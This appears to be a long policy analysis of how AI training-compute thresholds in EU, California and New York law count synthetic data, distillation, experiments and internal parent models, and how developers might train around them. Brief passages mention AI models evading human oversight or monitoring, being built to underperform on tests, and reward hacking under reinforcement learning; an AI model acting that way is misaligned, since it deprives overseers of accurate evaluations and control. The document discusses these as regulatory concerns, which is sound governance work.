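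The AI Office can demand documents from a provider and evaluate its model. The documents are more useful for checking the count, because an evaluation shows what the model can do but not how much text its developer discarded. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office's first formal requests concerned safety, security, copyright and summaries of training data. Employees may be the best source on compute missing from a provider's records. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened a channel for whistleblowers to report suspected breaches of the Act.

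Independent reviewers with access to internal records could also check a total, but the public might still have to trust their findings. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation in which METR concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator could examine such evidence in confidence.

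Published totals are hard to interpret without a counting rule. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The report does not specify whether the figure includes generating synthetic data. Including it may make no difference for a model well below 10^26 FLOP, but it could put a model just below that figure over California's threshold.

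The most useful improvement would be better records. Providers must document their assumptions, but the Commission's annex does not require them to keep logs of generated text. For each private synthetic dataset, the Commission could require a record of the generator's active parameters, the number of tokens it read and wrote, and the number the developer kept. An auditor could then recalculate the compute used to generate the data without seeing the text. A developer could still falsify these numbers, but the auditor could compare them with billing records, so the developer would have to invent a consistent set of records instead of leaving out an entry.

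## What can a developer gain by arranging training around the rules?

A developer can lower its count without falsifying records by choosing methods for which less of the compute counts toward the total. A model that stays below 10^25 FLOP avoids the EU's presumption of systemic risk and the extra duties that come with it.

How much a developer gains by keeping a model below the threshold depends on the company. A company whose main model is far above the threshold needs a safety process anyway, so it gains little by keeping a smaller model out of that process. A company that could keep all its models below the threshold would gain more. Erben and colleagues expected the problem to recur, because each new definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to follow the wording of the rule while defeating the purpose of the count.

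### Publishing the training data

The exemption for publicly accessible synthetic data offers a large reduction for little work. The hypothetical student in the previous section was 7% over the threshold. Its developer could bring it under by publishing about 450 billion of the 5 trillion tokens, if the discarded drafts behind those tokens also stop counting. If the drafts still count, the developer would have to publish about 1.8 trillion.

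The main drawback of publishing the data is that competitors get it too. Generating the full dataset would cost less than $6 million at the chip rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, but competitors could use the text to copy some of the parent model's abilities. They could also leave the compute used to generate it out of their own counts. Companies with closed models try to stop outsiders from collecting their outputs in bulk, so few of them would give away hundreds of billions of tokens to avoid some safety duties. Developers that already publish their data would get the reduction without giving up anything more.

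### Keeping the parent in-house

A company can use any amount of compute to train a parent, keep it in-house and release only students, because the parent's training doesn't count towards any student's total. The compute the parent uses to generate a student's training data does count. Training a student with 50 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which leaves 7 × 10^24 for generating data under the EU's 10^25 threshold. A parent with 300 billion active parameters could generate nearly 12 trillion tokens with that. One with 2 trillion could generate only 1.75 trillion, and if the developer kept a quarter of them, the student would get about 440 billion. Developers therefore get more training data under the EU's rule if they use medium-sized parents and filter lightly, since discarded tokens count too.

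The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that AI companies have unreleased internal models more powerful than their public ones. This makes the route practical, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it to avoid a threshold.

In the EU, the duties fall on a model's provider, and a company becomes a provider only by placing the model on the market. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market even without a public release if its internal use is essential to what the company offers customers or affects the rights of people in the EU. A parent model used internally to answer customers' hardest questions would clearly count.

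A parent used only to generate training data is a harder case. The product could not exist without that data, but the company finishes using the parent before it provides anything to customers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The company's position would be weaker if it kept running the parent to update the student every few weeks. The Commission could also treat parent and student as one model, so that releasing the student would place both on the market.

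This question does not arise under California's SB 53, because its duties apply to any company that has trained or started training a frontier model, whether or not it releases the model. A large developer's safety plan must cover the risks of using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state, normally every three months. The table assumes a parent above 10^26 operations and a developer with annual revenue above $500 million.

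| How the company uses the parent | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Only to train students | Probably no duties, unless the Commission considers this essential to a product or treats parent and student as one model | Safety plan, summaries of internal risks and incident reports |
| Behind the scenes in a product for customers | Full systemic-risk duties | The same, and possibly a transparency report |
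| As a released model | Full systemic-risk duties | The same, plus a transparency report |

Under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to publish a separate transparency report for a student model below 10^26 operations. The state would receive information about the parent model, but the public might learn very little about the student model it uses.

### Getting the data from another company

A developer can't lower its EU count by having another company generate its synthetic data, because the forward passes count no matter who runs them. If it uses an affiliate, the affiliate holds the records instead, but the compute still counts. The developer may still gain from any uncertainty about the size of the model that generated the data.

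Buying data in bulk through a commercial service would also be expensive. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the 20 trillion tokens used to train the hypothetical student would cost $200 million, while generating them on rented chips would cost under $6 million. Buying output therefore makes most sense for small, carefully chosen datasets, which add almost nothing to the compute count anyway.

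In California, the compute used to generate data in advance probably doesn't count, so a developer doesn't need to publish the data or buy it elsewhere to lower its total.

### Experiments and repeated runs

The EU count leaves out compute that helps a model only through what people learn from it, so a developer can gain by experimenting more. Suppose a model would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train with known methods. The developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP on trials and finds a better mix of data, which lets it reach the same capability with a final run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is higher, at 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but only the final run counts, so the model is now below the threshold.

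This is hard to call evasion, because the developer has found a more efficient method and can use it again. Mislabelling is a more serious problem. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, repeats a reinforcement learning run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP twenty times and releases the best result. If it labels the other 19 runs as experiments, it reports 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^25. The Commission's reasoning about discarded samples supports the higher figure, but the AI Office would need the developer's internal records to discover the other runs.

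### Spending the compute after release

No training threshold counts the compute a model uses to answer its users. A developer can therefore train a smaller model and have it reason for longer or try several answers. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, solved harder tasks when testers let them use more compute.

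The drawback is that each answer takes more computing. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and writes 1,000 tokens per answer. A model half the size takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train but needs 10,000 tokens per answer to do equally well. Each answer from the smaller model then takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^14. After 3.75 billion answers, the extra computing cancels out the saving from training. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would reach that point in under six weeks.

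This approach is therefore a poor fit for a popular chatbot. It makes more sense for a model that works on a few valuable problems, such as finding software vulnerabilities, some of which are also among the riskier uses of AI.

Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute a model uses to answer questions, because it is mainly the companies using a model that decide how much to use on each answer. But the EU does count the compute used to train a model to make good use of long reasoning, and the compute the model uses to write any private text for later training.

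### When the rules penalise good practice

Counting discarded samples makes careful filtering look like a larger training effort. Suppose two developers each train a student model on 2 trillion tokens from a parent with 200 billion active parameters. One keeps every token the parent generates, so generating the data takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The other keeps one token in ten, so generating the data takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which uses up most of the EU threshold before the student's training begins.

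Some of that difference is justified, because selecting the best answers can make a student more capable. But a developer may also discard text because it contains dangerous instructions, and replacing that text raises the count in the same way. The Commission could fix this by letting providers leave out samples rejected only for safety, but it would then have to check the reasons for rejection. Developers can also stop generating a bad sample after the first few hundred tokens, which saves money as well as FLOP.

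Merging creates a similar problem. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model, trains four copies separately for 1 × 10^24 each and merges them. The total is 1.1 × 10^25. If it instead keeps the best copy and discards the other three as failed branches, it can argue for a total of 8 × 10^24. The developer uses the same amount of compute either way, so the lower total gives it a reason to throw away useful work. Erben and colleagues note that merging parallel branches is already standard practice at some companies, and they warn more generally that thresholds could steer research away from promising methods that need a lot of compute.

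These penalties matter only near the threshold. A developer far above or below it stays on the same side whether or not it filters and merges.

A rule that covers too little of training can also distort development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently proposed an industry speed limit based on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. According to IT之家, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. The EU counts compute from both stages, which gives developers less reason to shift.

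### What do the backstops close?

In the EU, a provider has the systemic-risk duties from the moment its model has high-impact capabilities, even if the model's training compute is below the threshold. But under the Commission's guidelines, a provider currently has to notify the Commission only if its model crosses a compute threshold. A company that wrongly judged its student model to be less capable than the most advanced models might never tell the Commission about it.

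The Commission can then designate the model under Article 51(1)(b), either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can therefore designate capable or widely used models regardless of which gap in the rules their developers used.

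Designation may come late, however. A designated provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, whereas a provider that crosses the threshold and fails to notify is in breach from the day it crossed. A company that lawfully stays below the threshold can therefore expect at least a delay in those duties. Once designated, it can also ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if it has new reasons.

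The Commission's capacity is limited too. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. The scientific panel adds 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Union had sufficient tools. But testing a model properly can take a lot of computing, and Erben and colleagues warn that developers can design models to do badly on tests.

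The Commission could also revise its counting rules to close a loophole. Erben and colleagues describe a provider that plans a model around a technique whose compute the current rules don't count, then finds that the rules have changed before release. A transition period would make such changes fairer, but it would also let developers use the loophole for longer.

The table compares designation with SB 53 and with the distillation clause that New York's legislature removed from the RAISE Act.

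| Opening | EU designation | SB 53's duties on developers | New York's deleted clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing synthetic data | Can cover the student | Do not cover the student | Would have covered some students of very large parents |
| Keeping the parent in-house | Can cover the student, and the parent if it is on the market | Cover the parent but not the student | Would have covered many students as well as the parent |
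| Getting data from another company | Can cover the student | Do not cover the student | Would have covered some students of very large parents |
| Moving effort into experiments | Can cover the final model | Do not cover a final model below 10^26 | No effect |
| Moving compute to the time of use | Can cover the model if tests allow enough compute | Do not cover a model below 10^26 | No effect |

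SB 53's revenue test does not close any of these loopholes by itself, because it only adds duties for large companies that have already trained a frontier model. The law does not cover a company with $10 billion in revenue and no model above 10^26 operations. A spending test would be harder to avoid, because experiments, data generation and computing for users all cost money. But the federal FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal both combine their financial tests with a compute threshold.

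California could still adjust its approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) includes which companies to cover among the choices the state faces as it implements SB 53. For the in-house parent, a simple improvement would be to require a transparency report for any released model that a frontier developer trained mainly on its own frontier model's output. This would require changing the law, but it would avoid having to divide up the parent's compute.

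### Has any developer done this?

No developer is publicly known to have shaped a training run to stay below a threshold. Erben and colleagues considered one possible method, hiding compute by combining a large model with many slightly smaller ones, and found no evidence that it would become common.

Some companies have accused others of distilling their models without permission. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the year before, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Semafor also notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI, so the company has both a political and a commercial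 interest in the subject.

Generating the answers probably took little compute. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens and Claude had 200 billion active parameters (a figure assumed here for illustration), it took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 0.1% of the EU threshold. Leaving this out would hardly change a developer's total, but the answers might greatly reduce the training a student model needs to reach a given level of ability.

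In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, and say that companies doing this develop models sooner and spend less.

The advisory also contains the closest thing to a public dispute over a declared total. DeepSeek had put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million, a figure the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data acquired through distillation. The dispute is about money, and the compute involved may be minor. Generating 10 billion tokens with a model that has 500 billion active parameters takes 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the EU threshold. But the dispute resembles the one over counting rules,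 because a figure for the final training run can be accurate and still omit much of what made the model good.

Commercial motives can explain all of these practices. Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. If a student model has a twentieth of its parent's active parameters, generating each token takes a twentieth of the compute, and that saving is enough reason to train the student. Developers also experiment heavily on models far below any systemic-risk threshold, as AllenAI did with Olmo 3.

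The commercial explanation seems better on current evidence. But a company that also wanted to avoid a threshold would behave in much the same way, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had that motive. The lack of independent checks that Ansari describes also applies to developers who use distillation, fine-tuning or divided training runs to get around thresholds.

A cluster of totals just below 10^25 FLOP, or a developer publishing a large dataset shortly before its model was due to cross that line, would be stronger evidence that developers arrange training around the rules. The AI Office could look for a cluster, because providers of general-purpose models must document their training compute and supply the figure on request. However, the Act exempts qualifying open-source models without systemic risk from this duty, and their developers are the ones most likely to lose little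 by publishing a dataset.

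## Does the number still pick out the most capable models?

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms and considers training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

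Those models fall below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea, and frontier models could continue to do so. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26, even without limiting the speed of its research.

The disclosure covers most released models and no unreleased ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, points out that the strongest Claude models, Fable and Mythos, could still be above the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic also has stronger unreleased models. Its best internal model scored 186.3 in November on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer in California.

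### What did Anthropic count?

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on social media that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. As reported, he did not specify whether it also includes generating synthetic data or training parent models. 机器之心 describes the figure as compute for a single training run and lists synthetic data among the other things Anthropic needs compute for. This is only weak evidence that the company left data generation out, because the same list contains reinforcement learning, which McCandlish reportedly included.

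Reinforcement learning is unlikely to change the answer much. If Anthropic counted only the weight updates, also counting the compute used to generate the model's attempts would raise that stage from six operations per parameter to eight. Even if a model were trained entirely this way, the addition would take it past 10^26 FLOP only if its total was already above 7.5 × 10^25.

Synthetic data could matter more. Suppose a model has 200 billion active parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Generating 26 trillion tokens with a parent model that has a trillion active parameters would add 5.2 × 10^25, bringing the total to 10^26. If the developer kept a quarter of those tokens, synthetic text would make up only about a sixth of the training data. If the parent were the same size as the student, synthetic text would have to make up about four-fifths of the data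 to reach the same total.

If the parent's own training counted, a parent with a trillion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would put every one of its students over the threshold, because its training takes 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. These sizes are invented, since Anthropic has not published the real ones. They suggest that the disclosure could depend on the counting rule for Claude models that took around half of 10^26 FLOP, but probably not for those that took a small fraction of it.

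### How much is due to better algorithms?

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. A level of ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The same rate gives a way to compare disputes about counting with the effect of time:

| Change | Size of the change | Equivalent algorithmic progress |
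|---|---|---|
| Counting the text generated for the invented student in the worked example | 4 times | 9 months |
| Also counting its parent's training | 17 times | 19 months |
| Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 | 10 times | 15 months |

If a legislature chose the widest count on every question about synthetic data, better training methods would therefore offset the effect in less than two years.

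But the two causes overlap. To estimate efficiency, researchers compare what models can do with how much compute went into training them. If their compute figures leave out data generation and parent models, the gains from that compute look like better algorithms. A student model that matches its parent with a tenth of the compute would look like a tenfold improvement in method. The sixfold estimate probably includes some gains from uncounted compute, but it is hard to say how much.

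Applying the sixfold rate to models of every size would also be a mistake. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his illustration, with made-up numbers, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Three years at the sixfold rate would cut the compute needed to match a 10^25 FLOP model to less than 5 × 10^22, which is below the EU's mark for a general-purpose model. Davidson's point gives good reason to doubt that models this small will match those that exceeded the threshold three years earlier.

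Reinforcement learning weakens the link between compute and capability in another way, because a given number of operations can improve a model's abilities more than the same number used for pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Counting reinforcement learning in full doesn't fix this, since GPT-4.5 still has the higher estimated total even though GPT-5 is more capable.

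机器之心 gives figures from Kaplan's article that show how much models can improve after pre-training. The index in the table combines many tests into a single score and is Anthropic's internal version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. Lower loss means better prediction.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
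| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their pre-training losses were almost identical, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which had a lower pre-training loss. The losses can be compared only within each company, because OpenAI and Anthropic measured them on different text. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also credits reasoning models for recent gains. It found strong evidence of faster progress on three of the four capability measures it examined.

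### An early warning and the reply

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, anticipated much of this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to track. One of her examples was Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, an open model that came out seven months earlier. By the usual formula, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24, five times as much.

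Erben and colleagues accept that methods improve, but reply that prediction still gets better with more compute and that regulators can adjust the threshold or designate capable models below it. These positions are compatible, because compute can be a fair guide to which of this year's models are strongest even if it is a poor way to compare them with models from three years ago.

The experts' remedy works only if regulators adjust the threshold in the right direction. If the Commission had raised the EU threshold to 10^26, as the experts recommended in 2025, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have been below it, at least by the count Anthropic used.

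### Counting more, or moving the threshold

Counting more inputs would bring some of those models back over 10^26 and stop developers from lowering a total by moving work out of the main training run. But it would not account for better algorithms, and a small, carefully chosen dataset would still add almost nothing to the total. It would also settle what counts but make the total harder to verify, because the regulator would need records of text that the developer may have deleted or bought.

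Anthropic has instead called since June for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objects that smaller firms would bear costs that richer laboratories can absorb more easily. According to EconoTimes, he also argues that 10^25 is far too low for rules aimed at advanced AI, because leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times as much.

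The second part of Sacks's objection looks weaker after Kaplan's disclosure that most of the year's Claude models took less than ten times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's proposal also exempts developers below both of its financial tests, so a small firm could train a model with more than 10^25 operations without taking on the duties. Sacks's concern about cost is stronger for a firm that has just passed one of those tests and has to meet the same rules as a company many times its size. It would be stronger still if a legislature adopted the compute threshold without the financial tests.

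Lowering the threshold makes the counting rules more important. Generating 5 trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 4% of a 10^26 threshold but 40% of a 10^25 threshold. Leaving that compute out of the count would therefore misclassify many more models at the lower threshold.

Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. Most synthetic datasets become too small to affect whether a model crosses it, and the regulator has fewer models to supervise. Erben and colleagues proposed 10^26 FLOP mainly to reduce the number of models under supervision. Epoch AI identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, by June 2025 (*Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*), and the number must be higher now. Epoch AI also projected in 2025 that about 10 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

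*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have exceeded 10^26. The 10^26 figures may be too high. McCandlish says outsiders usually overestimate the compute used for Anthropic's models, and they may overestimate other companies' compute too. Counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data would raise the figures, but outsiders can't calculate by how much.

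The best objection to raising the threshold is that it makes supervision manageable partly by removing capable models from the regulator's view. If the threshold were set relative to the largest training run, the regulator would not have to choose a fixed number. Kumar and Manning forecast that about 14 to 16 models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. But a developer would need to know a competitor's compute total to tell whether its own model was covered. If the competitor left synthetic data out of that total, the threshold would be too low for everyone else.

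People disagree about where to set the threshold partly because they have different aims, and no single number can serve both of the following aims for long. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise or fall with the compute used at the frontier. A law meant to cover any model that could help someone make a biological weapon has a fixed target, so its threshold has to fall as methods improve.

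### Testing the model instead

A regulator could test what models can do instead of counting their training compute. A US executive order of June 2026 does this with classified benchmarks. Because the benchmarks are secret, developers can't train on the questions, but outsiders also can't judge whether the tests measure the right things.

Developers also can't test a model before it exists, but they can estimate its training compute, which was Heim and Koessler's original argument for using compute. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to assess risks before each new training run as well as before internal use and release. Before a training run there is no new model to test, so a law still needs some other sign that a planned model will be powerful.

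Tests are getting less informative too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". They work at METR, which specializes in evaluating models, so a government agency with less experience would probably struggle as well. Results also depend on how much compute the testers let a model use. A law based on test scores would have to set that amount, so it would still involve counting operations, but during testing.

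Pre-training loss is a possible compromise. It can be measured before reinforcement learning starts, without deciding which operations count. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee who considers loss a better measure than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. The blogger notes that loss also depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes it hard to compare across companies.

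The relationship between loss and ability doesn't seem stable either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. Radar Digital reports that capability scores have not accelerated to the same extent.

Kaplan's most practical objection is that developers could make loss look worse with almost no downside. For example, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training without weakening the finished product, and customers never see the loss. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse model or misreport the results. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is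 speeding up AI research. That seems more robust than any one measure, but a regulator would have to decide what to do when the results conflict.

### Regulating the developer

Rules based on a company's size or research spending avoid most disputes over individual models. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter's spending is about ten times the $1 billion research-spending threshold that Anthropic itself has proposed. No plausible way of counting synthetic data or failed experiments could bring the company below such a threshold, and companies already keep audited accounts.

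A spending test could miss capable models built by small companies if better algorithms and distillation make such models cheap. Spending can also be hard to assign when a company shares chips between research and customers or buys its data from an affiliate. These accounting problems are more familiar than the problems of counting compute, but not always easier. Even so, a spending test would suit the present situation fairly well, because the companies with the strongest models also spend enormous amounts on compute.

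California is considering a more specific measure. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes non-binding recommendations that the state published on 16 November. One would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* explains that the state could also gain the power to cap that amount. The legislature returns on 7 December.

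Such a figure would cover work that training thresholds miss, including experiments run by AI agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes something similar for the whole industry. It lists how a company allocates its compute as one of the things the public should be able to track.

But the state would need new counting rules. Suppose an agent writes 10 trillion tokens of training data, runs 50 small experiments on it and then starts a training run that an employee approved. The agent's own forward passes clearly count as AI doing AI research, and the experiments probably do too. Whether the training run belongs in the total depends on how much the employee's approval matters, and a company close to its cap would have an incentive to say it matters a lot.
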